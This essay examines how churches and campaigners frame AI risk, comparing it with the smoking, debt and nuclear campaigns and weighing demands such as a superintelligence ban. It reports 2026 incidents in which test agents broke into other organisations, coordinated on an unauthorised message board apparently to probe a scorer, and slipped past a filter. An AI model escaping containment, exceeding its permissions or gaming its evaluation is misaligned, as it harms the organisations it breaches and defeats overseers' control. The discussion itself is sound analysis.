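*Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* describes how people long treated smoking as a personal choice and began to condemn it morally once it was clear that second-hand smoke harms children. This is an encouraging precedent for campaigners on AI risk because no smoker intended to hurt anyone. Doctors could rarely say which child's illness came from whose cigarettes, so most of the victims were statistical. However, doctors could calculate the risk from real patients, and superintelligence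 has no past victims to count.

These findings support only a weaker version of the sceptic's premise. An audience has to believe that somebody is in danger, though it does not have to see a victim's face, and it assigns blame more easily when a specific agent has deliberately done wrong. Ketelaars's survey of demonstrators supports the point about agents. Small and Loewenstein found in a separate experiment that people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one.

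### People whom AI has already harmed

The sceptic's claim that there are no victims is false if it covers all of AI. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo expresses concern for the hidden workers behind the technology, including children who work in mines and people who label text or pictures so that a program can learn from them. In 2023 TIME reported that Sama, a contractor, had paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour to read descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter for such material. In a related case, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that moderators who had screened Facebook posts for Sama could sue Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya.

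The miners are harder to connect to AI. Many of the children dig for cobalt in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2019 relatives of children killed or injured in the mines sued Apple, Google's parent company, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla in the United States. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in March 2024, holding that companies do not take part in a forced-labour venture merely by buying cobalt through a global supply chain. These children are as easy to picture as any victim in this history, but the court considered the buyers too far removed from the mines. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, so a campaign about AI could put only a small part of the blame on companies that buy cobalt for AI.

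Families who blame chatbots for their children's suicides describe a much shorter chain of cause and effect. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

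The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI four months later. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his plans from his family. In November 2025, OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company was not responsible, that Adam had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

These cases have everything the sceptic finds missing from AI risk except intention. A parent can hold up a photograph, and the company is known. It is also easy to check whether the demands have been met. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. California passed a law that year requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

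Armies that use AI to choose targets do intend to kill, although not necessarily the people who die. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The sources said that officers often spent about twenty seconds on a target before approving a strike, although the army knew that the program was wrong in about a tenth of cases.

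The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Thousands of people died, but whether AI contributed to any particular death is in dispute, and outsiders cannot tell without the system's records.

### Agents that broke into other organisations

None of these people suffered because an AI system escaped its makers' control in the way people who warn of AI risk fear. The closest events so far took place in 2026 and involved AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

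METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, some as early as April. According to the Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

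These are acts with dates, and investigators have traced them to particular companies. Their legal consequences are still undecided. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

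The incidents injured nobody. The victims were the organisations whose systems the agents entered, and Gray's research helps explain why the public may not feel much for them. In a survey that he and his colleagues describe, people rated companies such as Google high on the capacity to act and low on the capacity to feel. People therefore readily see a company as a culprit, but few would march for it as a victim.

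### The mismatch

AI has harmed people, but not through the loss of control that AI risk concerns. If companies paid data labellers well, no child could talk to a companion chatbot, and an officer spent an hour on every target, all three campaigns would have succeeded, but an AI company could still start training a superintelligence. Likewise, a government ban on superintelligence would not raise the labellers' pay.

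A victim fits a demand if meeting it earlier would have spared that victim. A captive on a slave ship fits the demand to abolish the slave trade, because he would have stayed at home if Parliament had ended the voyages sooner. The Nigerian girl who could not go to school while her government was repaying its creditors fits the demand to cancel debt, if the government would have spent the savings on schools. A ban on superintelligence in 2020 would not have saved Sewell Setzer, but a rule against companion chatbots for minors might have.

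Campaigners against nuclear weapons had a similar problem, but the survivors of Hiroshima largely solved it by giving them identifiable victims. Stopping the arms race could not undo the survivors' injuries, but those injuries came from the same kind of weapon the campaigners opposed. By contrast, a chatbot harming a lonely teenager is a different kind of danger from an AI system seizing control from its makers.

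The agent incidents pass the test better. A rule that companies must not run agents they cannot contain would have protected Hugging Face, and it would also restrain anyone who wanted to build something far more capable. But the incidents left no injured person who could speak publicly for the campaign, so no present case both involves deaths and fits the demand. The incidents also support a demand for better containment more directly than a demand for a halt. OpenAI responded to them by pausing some of its training and strengthening its controls, and a citizen could reasonably think this was enough.

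Some campaigners would answer that competition makes companies release chatbots before they are safe for children, and that the same haste will lead them to build systems they cannot control. The chatbot deaths are relevant, because if a company could not foresee what its program would write to a 14-year-old, people have reason to doubt its predictions about stronger programs. But companies sell many defective products, such as faulty cars, that do not threaten civilisation, so the argument needs separate evidence that advanced AI could escape control.

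Opposition also comes from people who work on present harms. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues who had written a well-known paper on language models with her replied that the real harms of AI come from the acts of people and companies using it now. In their view, talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from exploited workers. This counter-frame has better answers to the four questions than the frame it opposes. A campaigner who cites those workers as evidence of AI risk should expect their advocates to object, particularly if the campaign asks for nothing that would help the workers.

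A church can support both causes without claiming that they are the same. A problem arises only when a speaker shows the congregation one person's suffering and then asks them to support a measure that would not have prevented that suffering. A listener who notices this may trust the rest of the case less.

### Training as the act

Treating the decision to train such a system as the wrong itself avoids the mismatch. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have since trained much more capable systems. Someone who says that a technology might kill everybody and then builds the next version is knowingly exposing other people to danger, whether or not anyone is harmed.

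On this account, everyone alive is the victim. The act is starting a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a company produces a new model. The agent is the company, and within it the executives who approve the run and could decide not to start it. A run can also have a definite date. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had kept its largest planned run on hold after the Hugging Face attack and restarted it on 28 August. The sceptic is therefore wrong to claim that AI risk involves no act and no agent.

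The law already punishes people for creating a danger. A drunk driver commits an offence even if he gets home without hitting anyone. But drunk driving had victims long before a strong movement formed against it. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. Police could also calculate how much alcohol increases the chance of a crash, because there had been so many crashes. Estimates of AI risk come from expert judgment, and experts disagree widely.

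One answer an AI executive could give is that training a model hurts nobody until the company releases it, so any wrong comes later. The incidents of 2026 weaken this answer, because the agents got out during tests. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent had slipped past a filter during a training run and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The breach was minor, but it happened before the model was released.

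An executive can also say that the 2023 warning was about future systems and that the one now in training is safe. This is harder to refute, because people who fear superintelligence do not usually claim that every new model could kill everyone, and nobody knows how many steps remain before one could. Each training run may then look nearly harmless, as one car journey does to a driver who worries about the climate. Campaigners need a way to tell dangerous training runs from the rest, and the executive's admission of a future danger does not give them one.

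The most common defence is that if one company stops, a less careful rival will continue. British slave merchants made much the same argument about the French. It is a weak defence of what one company does, since expecting somebody else to rob a house does not justify robbing it. But the prediction may be right, in which case a single company's refusal would not make anyone much safer. The nuclear freeze campaign dealt with the same objection by asking both superpowers to stop together.

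This frame is likely to meet the same resistance as Carol Gilbert's claim about nuclear weapons, because most people do not condemn a danger the way they condemn an injury. The case against AI companies is easier to make in two respects. Many citizens believe that nuclear weapons protect them. Some executives do claim that their country must build powerful AI before its enemies do, but the public has not had decades to get used to that idea. Campaigners can also cite the builders' own warnings, while defenders of nuclear deterrence seldom gave such plain ones. The case is still weak on intention, because an audience has to condemn people who say they mean well for being reckless about a harm that has not happened.

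### The frames compared

The table answers the four questions for the four older frames and the three that religious writers now apply to AI. Where a question has no answer in the text, the table gives the one campaigners supplied. The image of God has two rows because the arguments from degradation and from extinction are against different acts.

| Frame | Who is harmed? | By what act? | By whom? | What would count as stopping? |
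|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swords into ploughshares | Future victims of war, for whom survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki could speak | Making and keeping weapons | All armed nations, and in practice the nuclear powers and arms makers | Turning weapons into tools in Isaiah, and a halt to testing, production and deployment in the freeze campaign |
| Jubilee | People in indebted countries who go without clinics and schools | Collecting debts that a country cannot afford | A few rich governments, the IMF and the World Bank | Cancelling the unpayable debts by the end of 2000 |
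| Stewardship of creation | The earth and the poor | Misusing nature, with no sharp line between use and abuse | Humanity | Nothing definite, unless campaigners borrow a rule from economists or regulators |
| Sanctity of life | The unborn child, whose status is the point in dispute | Abortion | Doctors and clinics, and for some campaigners the woman as well | A legal ban, although abortions may continue after it |
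| Idolatry | God, and worshippers who lose their own judgment | Trusting or serving AI as people should trust only God | Users, and builders who promise salvation | Giving up the misplaced trust, which outsiders can rarely check |
| Babel and hubris | The builders themselves, or the workers they ignore | Building out of pride, imposing uniformity or valuing bricks above people | AI companies and the governments behind them | Unclear, because the story has no test for acceptable building |
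| Image of God, argument from degradation | People whom AI replaces, judges or deceives | Handing human responsibilities to machines | Companies, employers, officials and users | Keeping a person accountable for each decision, with no agreed rule for work or love |
| Image of God, argument from extinction | Everyone alive | Training an AI that its makers cannot control | The companies that train it | Not training such a system, once somebody has defined which systems count |

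## What religious campaigns on AI ask for, and who responds

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which also carries the evangelical ministers' letter to President Trump on its website, published a statement whose signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. The institute has counted more than 70,000 signatures.

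The statement contains no religious reasoning. It comes as close to the argument from extinction as the ministers' letter did, but does not include the ministers' aim of winning the AI race. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, signed it. So did Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

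### The statement rewritten as a debt demand

In 1998 debt campaigners asked for a one-off cancellation of the poorest countries' unpayable debts by the end of 2000, through a fair and transparent process. A demand about superintelligence with the same parts might read:

> By the end of 2027, the governments of the United States and China should ban every training run that uses more than a stated amount of computation. They should also let a joint inspectorate into their data centres.

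The date and the inspectorate are only illustrations, but the original sets no deadline and proposes no way of checking compliance. Its signatories also name no government, so no minister has had to refuse them.

Defining what the ban covers is harder still. Creditors have a record of how much they are owed, but superintelligence does not exist yet, so an inspector would have to look for signs that a company was approaching it. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. This measure is crude because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so a limit that is sensible now could miss a dangerous system in a few years.

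The signatories give conditions for lifting the ban but do not say who would judge whether those conditions had been met. Jubilee 2000 had a similar weakness, because it defined "unpayable" only loosely and the creditors set their own threshold. Unless someone defines "broad scientific consensus", companies could claim it exists based on their own scientists' opinions, and opponents could deny it indefinitely.

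Some of this vagueness may be deliberate. The institute describes its aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a short text suits that aim. Bannon and Benanti can sign the same sentence partly because it does not mention an international inspectorate, which many American conservatives would reject. The rewritten demand would be easier to enforce but would probably have fewer signatures.

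### Thirty-three principles

The institute's next text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), was much more detailed. It came out of a coalition that the institute gathered in New Orleans in January 2026, and was published in March. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations among the participants. The institute names the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association among the endorsers, along with a teachers' union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

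The declaration has 33 principles under five headings, and one principle repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. Several others would be easier to enforce. The "Off-Switch" principle requires that operators be able to shut down a powerful system promptly, which an inspector could test by ordering a shutdown. Another principle forbids systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human direction, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Chatbots would have to pass pre-release tests for effects such as increased suicidal thinking.

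Other principles cannot be checked at all. "AI development should prioritize solving real problems" is an exhortation that any company would accept. The text also includes no dates and names no legislature, and the signatories agree only with "the spirit of" it.

One principle would impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm. This might deter them, but nobody could prosecute them after human extinction, so the rules on shutdown and self-improvement matter more for preventing it.

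The declaration covers both AI risk and present harms to children, workers and privacy, so unlike the superintelligence statement, it offers something to people whom AI has already hurt. But it makes 33 claims, and few people will remember them all. The demonstrators whom Ketelaars surveyed were less likely to repeat any one claim the more claims a leaflet contained.

### "Disarm"

Presenting *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026, Pope Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and that he had chosen this strong word deliberately. According to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, he wanted governments, technology leaders and society to act before AI weakens human relationships, critical thinking and peace.

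In paragraph 110 Leo explains that to disarm AI means "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern", freeing the technology from monopolies and opening it to debate. He does not want people to reject technology, but he says that "merely regulating it is insufficient". These are changes in attitude and in the distribution of power, and a government could not certify that it had completed them. A reviewer in Commonweal complained that the long encyclical "contains multitudes and yet does not contain enough".

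Leo also means "disarm" literally, as keeping AI from firing weapons (America Magazine, 2026). On 30 October he encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In August, the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly asked members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, to decide at the November conference to negotiate a binding agreement (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). The same two offices had asked in 2023 for a finished agreement by 2026.

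This appeal specifies who must act and when, and anyone can see whether states open negotiations. Compliance with a ban would be harder to check, because a drone that waits for a human operator and one that does not may differ only in their software, which armies rarely show to outsiders.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, shows that a clear demand can have the Vatican's support without moving the governments it is aimed at. The Holy See ratified the treaty on the first day it could. Members may not develop, test, produce or possess nuclear weapons, so the treaty is much closer to what the Plowshares activists wanted than to the freeze. Its public list of members includes no nuclear-armed state.

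Leo has been less specific about the systems that worry people who warn of AI risk. In October he wrote that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled", and that people must reject some applications of AI when necessary. This states the principle behind a ban on uncontrollable AI well, but he did not say which systems fail the test or who should apply it. He also told a meeting at the Vatican that people who treat AI "merely as a race to be won" risk forgetting those left behind, a warning that an executive could accept without changing a company's schedule.

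At that meeting he called the need for international institutions the "most urgent" challenge. According to Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*, he asked for independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because people who suffer harm would then face a "faceless entity". *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter that campaigns for the pope's views, connects this with his meeting in November 2025 with Megan Garcia, whose son died after months of conversation with a chatbot. The connection makes sense, because Garcia could sue a company since the law holds the company responsible and not the chatbot. Legislators can meet the pope's demand on personhood by leaving the law as it is.

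The same newsletter reports some hostile replies. Peter Thiel said in June that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists" and in September called him a useful idiot for them. The insults reflect a real objection, that if American companies listen to a pope and Chinese companies do not, China will build the most powerful systems. Leo's remark about the race does not answer this objection. A reciprocal ban with inspections might answer it, as the freeze campaign recognized, and Leo has asked for institutions that could oversee such a ban.

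### What churches ask of themselves

Church bodies control their own money and their own use of AI, so they can change either without persuading a government. In November 2026 the American Catholic bishops revised their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions also follow. They will not invest in companies that develop AI "technologies that fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person", according to Associated Press' *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections*. Outsiders can check whether the bishops hold a company's shares, as they could when the Church of England sold its fossil-fuel shares. But an oil company is easy to recognise, and the guidelines as reported include no test for whether a technology safeguards dignity. The rule's meaning will be clearer once the bishops publish a list of the companies it excludes.

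The Asian bishops, meeting in Macau in October, directed most of their commitments at the Church itself. Daily Tribune's *Asian bishops urge safeguards on artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports plans for pastoral safeguards on AI, training in how to use it critically, and digital versions of Church teaching in local languages so that AI programs describe Christianity accurately. Their chairman for social communication spoke about the exploitative labour and environmental damage behind AI, but the commitments did not ask developers to address either problem.

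| Demand | Who must act? | By when? | How would anyone see compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Nobody named, though only governments could enforce it | No date | Impossible until somebody defines which systems count |
| Off-switch in the Pro-Human AI Declaration | Operators of powerful AI | No date | An inspector orders a shutdown |
| "Disarm" AI, meaning end its domination | Governments, companies and the public | No date | No test |
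| "Disarm" AI, meaning ban autonomous weapons | States meeting in Geneva | November 2026, for a decision to negotiate | States open talks, though breaches of a later ban would be hard to detect |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty | Every state | No date for joining | A public list of members, then inspections |
| American bishops' investment rule | The bishops' conference | In force since November 2026 | Its shareholdings, once it decides which companies fail |

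### Builders who ask to slow down

In September 2026 some of the people developing AI called for a slowdown. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same month with a warning that AI could kill all humans. In *Experts* (Christian 2026), two Catholic specialists on AI said that the calls for a slowdown were worth heeding and that the Church was already helping to shape the discussion.

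The promise about evaluators is the easiest part to check, since a company either admits them or does not. The company must let outsiders watch, but it does not have to stop if they are alarmed. A company that slows down may also still reach superintelligence, only a little later, whereas the signatories of the 2025 statement want it not to build superintelligence until the conditions are met.

Even so, the executives' words help campaigners. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did has conceded that the work is dangerous enough to restrain, so the only remaining question is how to arrange an agreement. Churches with members in many countries could ask several governments that question at once.

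### Pulpits and surveys

Congregations that fear AI do not necessarily support any of these demands. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who preached that "AI wants to be God", told Tim Higgins of the Wall Street Journal that America should not slow down and let China get ahead. He also hopes AI will find cures. He said that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me", because he expects to be ready for the rapture, though he worries about people who are not. Many evangelicals believe that Christ will take believers to heaven at the rapture.

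Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, reached a similar position from the same book of the Bible. Ta Nea's *Η Αποκάλυψη του Ιωάννη και η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports his speech in Moscow's Cathedral of Christ the Saviour, in which he said the prophecies of Revelation seemed closer to fulfilment than ever. He considered AI a greater challenge than nuclear energy, and warned that if autonomous systems controlled society's vital functions, they might come to regard human beings as superfluous. Few church leaders have stated this risk so directly. He wanted Russia, with its science and its Christian values, to take a leading role in controlling the technology.

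Hutchinson and Kirill both preach that the danger is severe, but each trusts his own country with it. Listeners who agree may end up supporting the competition between countries that makes a halt difficult. The disarmament activists Benford studied lost confidence when they dwelt on the scale of the threat. A prophecy of the end of the world could have the same effect, because people cannot vote to stop it.

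Other churches are organising around less apocalyptic concerns. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI in August 2026, and the National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement in October. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Higgins that churches are good at giving people a way to advocate for their vision of the common good. The debt campaigns support her claim, since letters and visits from churchgoers in a few districts helped persuade Congress.

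Surveys of believers have mostly been about their own use of AI. The Barna Group, which polls American Christians, found that 56 per cent of respondents thought AI helps bring contentment in life, 53 per cent thought it helps develop meaningful relationships, and 48 per cent would let it assist their spiritual growth. The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself* reports these figures and cites another survey in which two-thirds of church leaders used AI for research, communication and preparing sermons. A preacher who calls AI an idol is therefore likely to be addressing people who find it useful and may have used it recently.

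Pastors are more worried about doctrine. Barna found American pastors overwhelmingly concerned that AI could misinterpret the Bible, though most did not want it to avoid difficult theological questions (Mbah, *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*). Another report found that pastors widely favour rules on AI in churches, but that their churches mostly have none (Mbah, *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds*). Neither finding shows what pastors think about superintelligence.

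The polling on that subject covers the general public and comes from campaigners. The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its 2025 statement. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. In February 2026 the institute surveyed 1,004 likely American voters, and its *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, so the size of the majority depends on how attractive the institute made the alternative. People can also agree with a pollster about a danger and then never think about it again.

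None of these surveys compares one message with another, so they don't show whether a Christian who hears about Babel or the image of God becomes more willing to support a ban than one who hears a secular warning. They also don't show whether any such effect would last after a reply like Hutchinson's about China, or lead anyone to write to a legislator. An experiment like the one McCright and colleagues ran on climate change could test these questions. Their stewardship article made no difference to Christians, which is a reason to test religious messages about AI before relying on them.

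### Who is paying for the concern

Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* accuses the Future of Life Institute of buying religious support. The institute has invited religious groups to apply for grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for projects on "the challenges posed by the AGI race". Dossier lists a Buddhist initiative on AI, a Nigerian religious coalition and a Muslim-Christian coalition among the groups the institute has funded. The institute also funded a project to develop teaching materials on AI for pastors, imams and religious educators. Dossier links the institute to effective altruism, a largely secular movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and argues that such groups want to "launder their agenda through the pulpit".

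The institute is open about its interest in churches. It employs a liaison to American faith groups and co-sponsored the Vatican meeting where Leo spoke in October. The dispute is over whether the religious concern would exist without the institute.

The charge is weak for AI in general. Southern Baptists based both their 2019 principles and their 2023 resolution on the belief that humans are made in the image of God. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, spoke at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in October 2024, where according to Dossier he attacked "the hubristic pursuit of a digital god AGI". But three months later the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* still ranked existential risk below malicious use, an order the institute probably would not have chosen.

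The charge has more force for superintelligence, which few churches had raised on their own. The clearest evangelical demand on the subject is the letter by Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, which Dossier says the institute's representatives distributed to journalists. Days later, Moore and Tegmark appeared together on a panel at a conference the institute sponsored. But the two ministers want to win the AI race, which is not the institute's position, so the letter looks more like the product of a partial alliance than something the institute scripted.

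Dossier also treats a speech by Gerrit Gong, a leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, as an endorsement of the effective altruism movement because he said "we still need effective altruism". In the quoted passage, he goes on to ask for care and caution against unforeseen consequences, and it is unclear whether he meant the movement or simply altruism that works.

A grantee can reply that campaigners can get their facts and money from others and still believe what they say. British charities recruited the director of Jubilee 2000, and the American Catholic bishops heard evidence from weapons experts before they judged deterrence. Many of the anti-abortion activists whom Munson interviewed joined because a friend invited them and formed their convictions later. But a grant is a weaker tie than a friendship, and it gives the recipient a reason to keep agreeing. A congregation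 that learns of the money from a hostile newsletter may also distrust the preacher. Transformer's article on the 2025 statement includes a note that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher, and a church could print a similar note in its bulletin.

### Companies and clergy

AI companies have been approaching the same clergy. In late March 2026 Anthropic invited about 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders, academics and business people to its San Francisco headquarters for two days. They discussed how the company's chatbot, Claude, should respond to grieving users and those at risk of self-harm, and whether an AI could be a "child of God", according to *When the Algorithm Needs Absolution*, a hostile commentary by jdruckershow that draws on Washington Post interviews. By May Anthropic said it had met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

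Other companies have joined in. That spring, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York with Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint participants, among others. WFTV's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* reports that the organisers plan further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi, and hope to establish norms that companies will follow. Joanna Shields, a partner in the project and a former technology executive and British politician, argued that regulation cannot keep up and that most people building AI want to do right. Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's liaison to faith groups, thought there was "some aspect of PR to it".

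Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, raises a different objection in Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*. He argues that companies treat religion as a rule book from which to extract principles, which suits scriptural religions better than faiths centred on ritual or relationships. Altman, for instance, has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views, but an average would not help on abortion, where the traditions contradict one another. Sullivan, who attended one of Anthropic's meetings, was nevertheless impressed by how rigorously the company engaged with religion.

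The companies ask for advice on how a system should behave, which assumes that they will build it. This is a problem for a campaign against superintelligence. Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest who attended the March meeting, said that Anthropic's staff are "growing something that they don't fully know what it's going to turn out as". Under the biblical law about the dangerous ox, that uncertainty would be a reason to keep the animal in. McGuire concluded that people must build ethical thinking into the machine. His advice may make the chatbot kinder, and it would be valuable if the technology is coming anyway, but the company could follow it without stopping anything.

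The contact does not always favour the companies. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had tried without success to change the Vatican's view on whether AI could be conscious. Altman responded on social media that he was "very uncomfortable" with people ascribing religious force to AI models and considered it a safety problem. Fourteen Catholic thinkers supported Anthropic's refusal on weapons after the Trump administration blacklisted the company from federal contracts in a dispute over military uses of Claude. In a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, they argued that lethal autonomous weapons need direct human moral oversight.
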